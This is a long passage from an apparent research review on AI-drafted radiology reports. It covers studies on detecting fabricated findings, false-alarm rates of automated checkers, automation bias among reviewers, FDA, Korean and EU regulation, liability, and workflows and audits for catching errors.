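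The evidence on image checks for CT comes from Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*. They collected corrections that senior radiologists had made to trainees' reports on abdominal CT scans, and added plausible but false corrections written by GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-plus then judged whether the scan supported each proposed correction.

The models were right on 46% to 69% of the mixed set of 274 corrections, depending on the model and how much of the scan it received. Always answering "agree" would have been right 48% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but on the real corrections alone its accuracy was at most 66%, while always agreeing would have scored 86%. It rejected or doubted many corrections that a radiologist considered right. Giving the models more slices of the scan did not reliably help. The results suggest that checking a CT report can be as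 hard for a model as writing one, although these models are no longer the newest and the test scans came from only 30 patients.

### Proofreading the text

Language models are better at finding errors visible in the text, such as a fracture that is on the right in the findings but on the left in the impression. In the proofreading experiment by Gertz and colleagues, *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the 150 errors and senior radiologists caught 89.3%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

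The same review describes a test of left-right errors in 898 reports. A generative AI tool called ATARI was 97.4% accurate with the text alone and 98.3% accurate with the images as well. The images added so little that most of these errors must have been apparent from the text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested the language model Qwen3 on 95,582 real X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found an error in the text of 4.6% of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with an error, and 90% of its flags were correct. On a smaller set of faulty reports, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. But neither Qwen3 nor the radiologists had access to the images, and the study excluded errors that only an image could reveal.

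Language models that proofread reports can also miss obvious errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted one error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the reports overall, but only 34% to 48% of those with a physically impossible finding, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Among reports with a wrong anatomical location, it flagged 82% of CT reports and 49% of MRI reports. The researchers used a simple prompt. They also did not test the models on the original reports, so the results don't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

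The invented draft about the 58-year-old man would probably pass a proofreading check, because its five errors do not contradict one another. AI drafts may also contain fewer typing errors and contradictions than reports dictated in a hurry, so the check would have less to find.

For unsourced statements, a simple rule might work better than another language model. The drafting system can record what the model received, and if that included no prior study, software could flag words such as "unchanged" and any mention of an earlier scan. It could also flag every mention of a phone call, because a model that only writes text can't have made one. Such a rule would still miss wording not on its list. The detection studies above provide little evidence on this kind of error, because Zhang and colleagues favoured reports with few comparisons, and Sun and colleagues excluded corrections that mentioned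 earlier scans.

### AI judges and missing information

An AI judge is a language model that compares a text with its source and reports any problems. In a study published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested judges on notes from medical consultations, using the transcripts as the source. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version with an error. Eight versions of the judge scored the notes. A judge that scores at random would score the faulty note lower half the time, counting ties as half.

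The judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to omissions leaving the judge no text to check, unlike invented statements.

Asking the judges to look for missing information did not solve the problem. With this instruction, two of the judges flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of notes without one. The best remedy was to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes.

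The judges are good at catching invented statements, which is encouraging for fabricated findings, but this depends on having a reliable source to check against. When Fox and colleagues gave the best judge clinical texts with no source, it caught 51.3% of the texts that contained an error, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In radiology, the source is the image. A judge could compare a draft with a list of findings only if another model or a radiologist had read the image first, and errors in that list would lead to errors in the judge's results.

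### The cost of false alarms

A checker can seem accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of drafts that contain an error and 10% of those that don't. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 drafts.

| Drafts with an error | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (11%) | 99 | 89 | 53% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |
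| 1 (0.1%) | About 1 | 100 | 1% |

The first row uses the rate of false findings from Hong and colleagues' chest X-ray study. At that rate, the checker's alarms would be worth investigating. As drafts improved, there would be fewer errors but almost as many false alarms, so reviewers would have less reason to take an alarm seriously.

Zhang and colleagues report that even good drafting models can hallucinate in about 40% of their sentences. At that rate, RadFlag's 73% precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of true sentences. If a better model hallucinated in only 2% of its sentences and RadFlag's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of RadFlag's flags would be correct.

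Proofreading software can raise mostly false alarms on real reports. AuntMinnie describes a test in which GPT-4 checked 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had considered error-free. Only about 5% of its alarms were correct, although 14% of the false ones were potentially useful.

In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reduced false alarms by splitting the work into steps. One model extracted the relevant text, a second looked for errors, and a third pass rechecked each suspected error. They tested the method on 1,000 real reports, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. A single prompt flagged 192 reports, of which 12 had a real error. The three-step method flagged 88, of which 14 had a real error, so a reviewer would still have to check about six flagged reports to find one error. The researchers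 reviewed only the flagged reports, so the number of errors that both methods missed is unknown. Like other proofreading tests, this one covered only the text.

### Could a "checked" label make reviewers less careful?

Reviewers could look less closely at a draft if a label says software has checked it. None of these studies tested such a label, but the experiments on automation bias give reason for concern. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers found far fewer cancers when they used software that had failed to mark them. A draft with no warnings might reassure a reviewer in the same way.

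Even a useful checker could then make the signed reports worse. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of false findings without software, and a new checker flags 30% of them. If reviewers correct everything it flags and still catch 70% of the rest, the overall catch rate rises to 79%. If the label lowers their catch rate for unflagged false findings to 50%, the overall rate falls to 65%. The checker improves the overall rate only if reviewers catch more than about 57% of the false findings it misses.

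The risk is greatest when the label implies more checking than the software did. A proofreading program that never reads the image might mark a draft "checked" even though it reports a false pneumothorax, and a reviewer could easily take the label to mean that the finding is real. With a more precise label, such as "no contradictions found in the text; image not checked", the reviewer would at least know what remains to be checked. Showing only warnings would avoid the misleading label, but reviewers could still learn to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

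## What do regulators require of report-drafting AI and its human reviewers?

In the United States, software that drafts a report from an image is a medical device, and companies cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. South Korea has approved two such products for chest X-rays. US and European rules rely on a qualified person to check what the software writes, but a product could meet those rules without anyone measuring what share of a draft's errors that person catches.

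### Reading the image makes software a device

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals, such as a heart tracing.
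2. It works with medical information, such as test results, written reports or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA counts radiographs, CT, MRI and ultrasound as medical images, so a vision-language model that drafts a report from any of them fails the first condition, however carefully a radiologist checks the draft.

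The January revision loosened the rules for software that works only with text. The 2022 version required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that summarises a radiologist's own findings for the report and includes a specific diagnostic recommendation. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. If the program also analyses the image or makes measurements, the device rules apply.

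Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the updated guidance "opens the door" for many uses of language models but hardly affects traditional radiology AI. He also warned that a professional might not catch a wrong recommendation.

A text-only program can fabricate too. Suppose a radiologist dictates "consolidation at the right base" and the program's summary reads "right-sided pneumonia, increased since 3 March". The comparison with 3 March is as unsourced as one written by a vision-language model, but the FDA may never have examined the program. Because the radiologist has just dictated the findings, they should spot an addition more easily than someone checking a draft they had no part in.

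Some products are harder to classify. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool, on sale since June, that puts findings from other AI models into the radiologist's usual template. The FDA counts a summary of results from legally marketed detection software as medical information, so a company could argue that a tool like this does not analyse images. But the FDA's example of a report summary starts from a radiologist's findings, not an AI model's, so the question remains open. The classification makes little difference to the reviewer, because if the detection model reports a pneumothorax that isn't there, the draft will probably repeat it either way.

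The ACR also concludes that software that analyses images to generate diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight, and that the FDA's authority generally extends to online services that interpret scans directly for consumers, possibly without a professional checking the result. The college's *PFCC AI Patient Handout* warns patients that AI alone may not have information about their history and symptoms, and that it can make mistakes, especially on complex or uncommon findings.

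### What the FDA expects a reviewer to need

The fourth condition reflects what the FDA thinks a professional needs to check software properly. The FDA advises developers to explain which inputs the software requires and to point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the patient in question. A reviewer who saw a notice such as "no prior study received" in a drafting tool would know that "unchanged since March" had no basis. But this advice is for developers seeking the exemption, which image-based drafting tools cannot get.

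The FDA also discusses automation bias under this condition, including errors of commission and omission. It states that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth condition.

Cooley calls this reasoning controversial, since doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA cites only one paper to support its concern, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is thin support, but more recent experiments with mammograms and brain scans show the concern is justified. They also suggest it shouldn't be limited to emergencies, because radiologists followed wrong advice on scans that didn't require an immediate decision.

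Hospitals may most want AI-drafted reports where reviewers have the least time. In June 2026, Palmer reported that Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within a month. Its chief clinical innovation officer expected the tool to have the biggest immediate impact in those units.

### Testing the radiologist and the software together

For software regulated as a medical device, the most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what evidence companies should submit and how they should manage a product over its lifetime. It distinguishes standalone tests, which compare the software's output with the correct answer, from reader studies, which compare professionals using the software with professionals working without it. The FDA says reader studies usually provide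 the main evidence for devices that help doctors interpret images.

A reader study is a better test of safety than the model's accuracy alone, because it includes the effects of automation bias. But it measures whether radiologists do at least as well with the device as without it, not whether they correct its errors. A drafting tool that prevented many omissions could pass even if radiologists left most of its false findings in, unless the FDA also asked how often they caught such errors.

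Elsewhere in the draft guidance, the FDA acknowledges that users of complex neural networks "may not be able to easily and independently verify" the output. It also tells companies to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all, and to test whether users can perform them safely.

Deleting a false pneumothorax looks like a critical task, since leaving it in could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. If the FDA agreed, a company would have to test whether radiologists delete it. A company may not need to submit such a test for a device without critical tasks. The FDA suggests that developers of more complex devices could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. If the drafts contained known errors, the study could measure how often radiologists caught them.

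Several other recommendations address problems that affect drafting tools:

- **Rejected images.** Some software refuses to process images it considers poor, which can remove the hardest cases from a test. The FDA recommends also calculating the result as if the software had failed on all of them. If a tool refused 10% of films and wrote correct drafts for 95% of the rest, its worst-case accuracy would be 85.5%.
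- **Differences between users.** Companies should analyse results by the user's skill where it is relevant. Inexperienced readers followed wrong advice more often in most of the automation-bias experiments, so an average could hide a serious problem among residents.
- **Explanations.** The FDA warns that heatmaps and similar aids can mislead users if companies do not design and test them well.
- **Updates.** A company can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model, and can then make those changes without a new application. This lets it fix errors quickly, but radiologists may not notice that a familiar tool has started to make different mistakes.

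None of this is binding. The version the FDA published in January 2025 is a draft, and even final guidance only makes recommendations. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, planned to issue a final version. The FDA's fiscal year 2026 agenda put it on the B-list, the lower-priority group.

### How independent is a drafting tool?

The FDA has also sought advice on generative AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that does not make the agency's rules. In November 2024, the committee discussed what evidence generative AI devices need before they go on sale, how to manage their risks, and how to monitor them afterwards. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered mental health devices and is less relevant to radiology.

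In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the same broad topics and asked for comments. Reuter (2026) notes in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the agency is considering the technology's "unique risks" as well as its promise. The discussion paper creates no obligations, but it shows how the FDA might classify drafting tools.

The FDA's paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

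A drafting tool ranks high on the second axis because a false pneumothorax or a missed tumour can cause serious harm. Its place on the first depends on what reviewers do. The tool has little independence on paper, since a radiologist must approve every word, but it operates almost independently when a tired radiologist signs its drafts unchanged. In Hong and colleagues' second study, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose considerably over time. The FDA could underestimate the risk if it judges independence by the instructions for use. Records of how long reviewers spend on drafts and how many errors they correct would give it a more realistic picture.

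By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing views, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies all contributed. The American Medical Association has separately called for oversight that matches the level of risk.

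### Designations in the United States and approvals in South Korea

Three American designations and two Korean approvals are easy to confuse, but only the approvals allow a company to sell its product.

| Product | Country | Status | What it drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | United States | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |
| First Read | United States | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |
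| Harrison.ai's drafting software | United States | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 | Reports based on current and earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history |
| AIRead-CXR | South Korea | Approved by April 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |
| M4CXR | South Korea | Approved June 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |

A breakthrough designation gives a company more frequent contact with the FDA, some flexibility in designing trials, and prioritized review of its application. The company still has to show that the device is safe and effective. Palmer notes that nearly 1,300 products have the designation and that the FDA does not usually explain why a device qualified.

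According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's own announcement, only 16% of designated devices have ever received authorisation. Many of the others may still be in development, but the figure shows that designation is far from a guarantee of authorisation.

A designation can also cover less than the product does. Aidoc intends First Read to cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). But according to Palmer, the designation applies specifically to detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. A radiologist who hears that First Read has "breakthrough" status could easily assume it covers every sentence in the drafts.

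The companies' preliminary results mostly concern speed and missed abnormalities. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's internal data showed an 18% gain in efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in detecting various findings. Harrison.ai says its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. These figures suggest that drafts could reduce omissions, but they don't measure how many false findings radiologists would have to remove.

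As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any tool that drafts reports from images, and American practices used such tools only in studies that an ethics board had approved. At the end of November, First Read and Harrison.ai's software were still investigational. Ethics boards can require safeguards for patients in a study, but their approval does not establish that the software works.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline for approving generative AI devices in January 2025. That April, it approved the country's first clinical trial of generative software for drafting X-ray reports, according to *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea* (Yoo, 2025). The software's maker, Soombit.ai, also makes AIRead-CXR.

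More is public about the evidence for M4CXR, which drafts text on 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. Kim (2026) reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* that its maker ran a trial with existing images from several hospitals, comparing the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. The drafts were "non-inferior", meaning their error rate was not worse than the radiologists' by more than a margin set in advance. The company reports the same result for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people being screened, and across all hospitals and age groups.

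This kind of evidence depends less on the reviewer than a reader study does. If drafts contain no more wrong diagnoses than radiologists' reports, patients would be about as safe on average even if reviewers signed every draft unchanged. But the trial compared drafts with radiologists' reports, so it does not show how well radiologists correct the drafts. A count of wrong diagnoses might also leave out an invented phone call.

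The result also depends on the reference standard. AIRead's results in Seoul showed that a drafting tool can look better than radiologists to readers who see only the radiographs, yet have far more false findings when its reports are checked against CT. DEEPNOID plans to extend M4CXR to CT and MRI, and its chest X-ray results would be little evidence of how well it performs on those scans.

### Awareness of automation bias in European law

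The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would normally class report-drafting software as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), and disregard or override that output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

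These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 relies heavily on awareness of automation bias, which may not be enough. In the automation-bias experiments, wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a course on AI and residents who had doubts about it. A hospital could teach every radiologist about automation bias and still have a low catch rate. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure the actual rate.

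The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has a programme called AI Airlock for working out how to regulate new AI devices. Its first round included a related kind of tool, Philips software that writes the impression section of a radiology report. The World Health Organization warns of automation bias among health professionals in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include vision-language models. The guidance is advice to governments, companies and hospitals, not law.

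### Who answers for a signed error?

When a fabricated finding harms a patient, the radiologist who signed the report is the obvious person to blame. In the United States, courts decide under state law whether a doctor was negligent. FDA authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but it would not excuse a radiologist who failed to check a draft. A court would be more likely to ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have noticed the error.

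The answer may depend on the kind of error. A radiologist who leaves a large false pneumothorax in the report had the evidence against it on the screen. Leaving in an invented phone call could be even harder to defend, because the radiologist has signed a statement about their own or a colleague's actions that they could have checked. A false comparison with earlier scans is less clear-cut if the software never showed which scans it had received.

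Companies reinforce this division of responsibility when they promise that the radiologist stays in control. Harrison.ai, for example, says the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. That protects patients only if the review works, but it also lets a company argue in its defence that the draft was preliminary and a professional accepted it. An injured patient may still be able to sue the manufacturer over a defective product. This should become easier in the EU for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, when a new product liability directive that explicitly covers software takes effect.

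Fear of being sued does not always make reviewers more accurate. In the aneurysm experiment, it made two radiologists inclined to follow up marks they doubted. It could also lead a radiologist reviewing an AI draft to soften a false finding to "cannot exclude" instead of deleting it, which might feel safer but could still lead to an unnecessary scan for the patient.

Who is held responsible for an error also affects whether regulators learn about it. US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. If a hospital keeps only the signed report, a fabricated finding will look like the radiologist's own mistake, and nobody may think to tell the manufacturer. Keeping the draft too, as Northwestern does, would let investigators see who or what introduced the error.

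## How much can each review workflow detect?

Clinicians have several chances to catch a fabricated finding, from when the radiologist opens the scan to when a surgeon or the patient notices that the report is wrong, sometimes months later. What they can catch depends mostly on the information they have at that point. The table compares the options. Much of the evidence comes from marking software, templates or other fields, and none of it measures how often clinicians catch fabricated findings in draft radiology reports.

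| Review step | Can expose | Tends to leave | Extra time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image before the draft | False findings, omissions | Unsourced statements | None in one experiment | Veterinary X-rays |
| Editing the draft while reading | False findings | Omissions, unsourced statements | Usually negative | Chest X-rays |
| Confirming each statement | False findings, unsourced statements | Omissions | Possibly more than the draft saves | A proposed design |
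| Second reader | False findings, omissions | Errors that both readers make | Up to a full second reading | CT reports by trainees |
| Sampled peer review | Common errors | Rare errors | A few cases a day | Audits of ordinary reports |
| Discovery after signing | Invented history, missed disease that progresses | False findings that seem to have healed | None for the reviewer | CT scans for lung clots |

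### Reading the image first

A radiologist who reads the scan before opening the draft can compare the draft with their own findings. They can easily see when it leaves out an abnormality they found, so this order should help most with omissions.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two workflows in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. When the AI was wrong about findings on which radiologists normally agree, the false-positive rate was 36% for those who read the image first and 41% for those who saw the AI's answers immediately. The false-negative rates were 25% for those who read first and 27% for the other group. With so few participants, these differences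 could be due to chance.

Reading first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image, but it made the AI less useful. The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). Revisions might be more common with a draft, because a radiologist who disagrees with it has to delete a sentence, while these radiologists could leave their answers alone.

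Software can also reveal the AI's result before the radiologist has read the image, so that the radiologist is no longer reading first. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had classified a mammogram as normal. Some used the AI viewer to read the mammograms labeled normal, then switched to other software for the rest.

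### Editing the draft while reading

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of eight residents and medical students as they reported 35 bedside chest radiographs in three ways: typing free text, filling in an empty template, and correcting a template that AI had already filled in. The study measured the reports' agreement with a panel of six experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

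| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Novices' gaze on the image | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| More experienced readers' gaze on the image | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Agreement with the experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Most of the time saved came from the template rather than the AI. Novices looked at the image for less than a third as long with the AI-filled template as with free text, while the more experienced readers' habits hardly changed. Gaze did not differ significantly between the empty and AI-filled templates, so it's unclear how much the AI contributed to the change in gaze.

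With both templates, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs, where the invented draft placed its pneumothorax. This is probably because the template had no field for pneumothorax. A draft could have a similar effect if reviewers check only the areas it mentions.

The AI alone agreed with the experts more closely (0.81) than the readers who corrected its entries did. Judged against the experts, the readers' changes therefore made the entries less accurate overall. The AI had an advantage because it was trained on radiographs and reports from the same hospital, and Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that it was a work in progress. The readers also used the AI-filled template last, on films they had already seen twice, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

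Software can also offer text in small pieces while the radiologist types. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, had three radiologists report 50 chest X-rays with and without such a tool. It showed the next few words in grey, and the radiologist could accept them with the Tab key or keep typing. The radiologists saw about ten suggestions per report and individually accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of them.

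Average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. One radiologist was 27% faster, while the one who accepted the fewest suggestions was 9% slower. Pellegrini and colleagues also found that writing time fell 18% for the reports that had taken longest unaided. That result is weaker than it looks, because reports that took unusually long once tend to go faster the next time, even without AI.

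Acceptance rates don't measure how many errors radiologists caught, because the researchers did not record which suggestions were wrong. They used software to compare the finished reports with the original ones and found no clear change in the accuracy of the findings. They also found that the suggestions depended partly on the words already typed, so a radiologist who types "the effusion has" might be offered "increased" with no earlier scan to support it.

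### Confirming statements one by one

Neither of these ways of editing requires the radiologist to open the archive. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes software that shows the source of each drafted statement, such as a measurement or an earlier report, and flags claims without support. In the invented draft, it would flag "increased since the radiograph of 3 March" because no earlier report supports it. The design is therefore better suited to catching unsourced statements than the other workflows, but the paper does not show how many errors reviewers would catch with it.

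A link to a source doesn't make a statement true, so if the source for a reported pneumothorax is "AI model output", the radiologist still has to look at the lung. For ultrasound measurements, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises the operator to check that the software has placed its markers on the right structure, and to measure again if in doubt. The same check would expose the 18 mm nodule on either CT or a radiograph.

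The main drawback is time. Confirming 15 statements at five seconds each would take 75 seconds, while the radiologists in Hong's first study saved only about 14 seconds per chest X-ray by using drafts. A hospital could limit the requirement to statements about comparisons, measurements and phone calls, which a radiologist often can't check from the image alone.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes the same problem outside radiology. Three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only 8.3% of the content on average, but they did not report saving significant time. They were responsible for the whole text, so they had to check the accurate parts too.

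Confirming statements does little to expose omissions, because a missing finding has no sentence to confirm. The exception is when the draft wrongly states that something is normal, because a radiologist who has to confirm "the lungs are clear" has a reason to look at the lungs. However, someone who confirms dozens of such sentences a day may start to click without looking.

### How many errors remain in signed reports

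The number of errors that reach signed reports depends on both the model and the reviewer:

errors signed = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate) + errors the reviewer adds

Lim and colleagues found unsourced statements in 5.4% of MedGemma's drafts and 0.3% of AIRead's. At those rates, counting one error per affected draft, 10,000 drafts from each model would contain 540 errors for MedGemma and 30 for AIRead. If reviewers caught 90% of MedGemma's errors, 54 would remain. If they caught only half of AIRead's, 15 would remain. Even without review, AIRead's drafts would contain fewer unsourced statements than MedGemma's reviewed drafts.

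However, if reviewers become less vigilant as errors become rare (the prevalence effect), reducing the error rate also reduces the catch rate. Suppose an update halves MedGemma's error rate to 2.7%. With a catch rate of 90%, 27 errors would remain per 10,000 reports. At 80%, 54 would remain, the same as before the update, and at 70%, 81 would remain. It takes a smaller drop in the catch rate to cancel out a small improvement in the model than a large one.

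Reviewers can also add errors by deleting a true finding or typing the wrong side. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries, warns that clinicians' edits may introduce mistakes or information that the patient's records don't support. If radiologists added an error to one report in 500, they would add 20 errors in 10,000 reports, more than the 15 left over from AIRead's drafts. The results from Khoobi's readers suggest that hospitals shouldn't assume reviewers add no errors.

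### Second readers and sampled peer review

A second reader helps most when the two people miss different things. If each independently catches 80% of errors, 4% get past both. If the second reader catches only half of what the first missed, 10% get past both. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the retina, likewise notes that a further reader can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not make the same ones.

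On CT, second readers find many errors in trainees' work. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants' final reports differed from the provisional ones for 14% of 1,250 scans, and 6% had a major discrepancy. These figures don't show how many errors the consultants missed. Health Imaging describes a second-read programme that found significant discrepancies in 176 of more than 9,000 reports. These came from 139 radiologists, so a hospital that double-checked only its weakest readers would have missed most of them.

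Many practices check only a sample of scans because reading every scan twice is expensive. Diagnostic Imaging reports that one practice aims to review 1–2% of its volume and another reviews about 5%. If 10,000 signed reports contained 15 fabricated findings, a 2% sample would include 0.3 of them on average, and a 5% sample would include 0.75.

A random sample with no serious errors can therefore be misleading. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes an abdominal imaging department that randomly reviewed nearly 1,700 cases in a year and found 44 minor discrepancies and nothing more serious. When radiologists in the same department instead submitted cases in which they had found an error, the 190 cases collected in a year included 94 significant errors and 36 major ones.

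Submitted cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unsubmitted. The radiologist David Larson, quoted in Radiology Business, says this approach, called peer learning, gives up knowing how often errors occur in order to learn from them. But scoring random cases may not show how often they occur either. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, write that nobody has shown that such scoring validly measures radiologists' performance. One possible reason, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, is that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues. They may criticise software more freely, but a colleague will still have signed the AI-drafted report.

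### How many reports an audit needs

If a share *p* of reports contain an error, the chance that an audit of *n* random reports includes at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an error occurs in 0.3% of AI-drafted reports, auditors need to review about 1,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. This assumes that they recognise every error. They would need about 2,000 reports if they caught half, and about 3,000 if they caught a third. Radiologists typically peer-review three or four cases a day, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so a group of ten would need 25 to 33 working days to review 1,000. It would take longer if some of the reviewed reports had not begun as AI drafts.

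Finding one error is also much easier than measuring how common errors are. To estimate a rate of 0.3% to within 0.1 percentage points, a hospital would have to audit about 11,500 reports. If auditors found no errors in 1,000 reports, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Auditors also make mistakes. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, simulated audits in which 100 radiologists misjudged 17% of scans and the reviewers were about as fallible. When a reviewer saw a moderate abnormality where the first radiologist had reported none or only a mild one, the reviewer was right 60% of the time. The first radiologist was right in 34% of these cases, and both were wrong in the other 6%. The researchers, most of whom worked for the company Covera Health, suggest having three people review a subset of scans and using their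 disagreements to correct the results for the rest.

When errors are rare, auditors, like automated checks, can raise more false objections than correct ones. Someone would therefore have to check each objection against the image and the records before counting it as an error.

### Edit logs

Software can record every change a radiologist makes to a draft, which gives a hospital data on all its reports instead of a sample. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies recommends talking to any radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. If five of the 100 results were wrong, the radiologist caught at most one of them.

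This rule would have correctly identified Radiologist 2 in Matsumoto and colleagues' eye-tracking study, who often followed wrong boxes. Radiologist 2 agreed with the software on 94.6% of films, although it was supposed to be right on only about 80%. The other two radiologists agreed on 71.4% and 77.4%. But a hundred cases is a small sample. A tool that is 95% accurate will make at most one error in a hundred cases about 4% of the time, so even a perfect reviewer would occasionally look suspicious. A radiologist who accepts 95 of the hundred results could also have rejected five correct ones and accepted all the wrong ones.

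Logs can show that radiologists' behaviour has changed, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or started checking them less carefully.

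Data on mouse movements were inconclusive. Radiologists who moved the pointer over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who did this for 8% of alerts and among those who did it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the less active group bypassed the software while the most active group examined its output closely, which would mean that opposite habits produced the same agreement rate.

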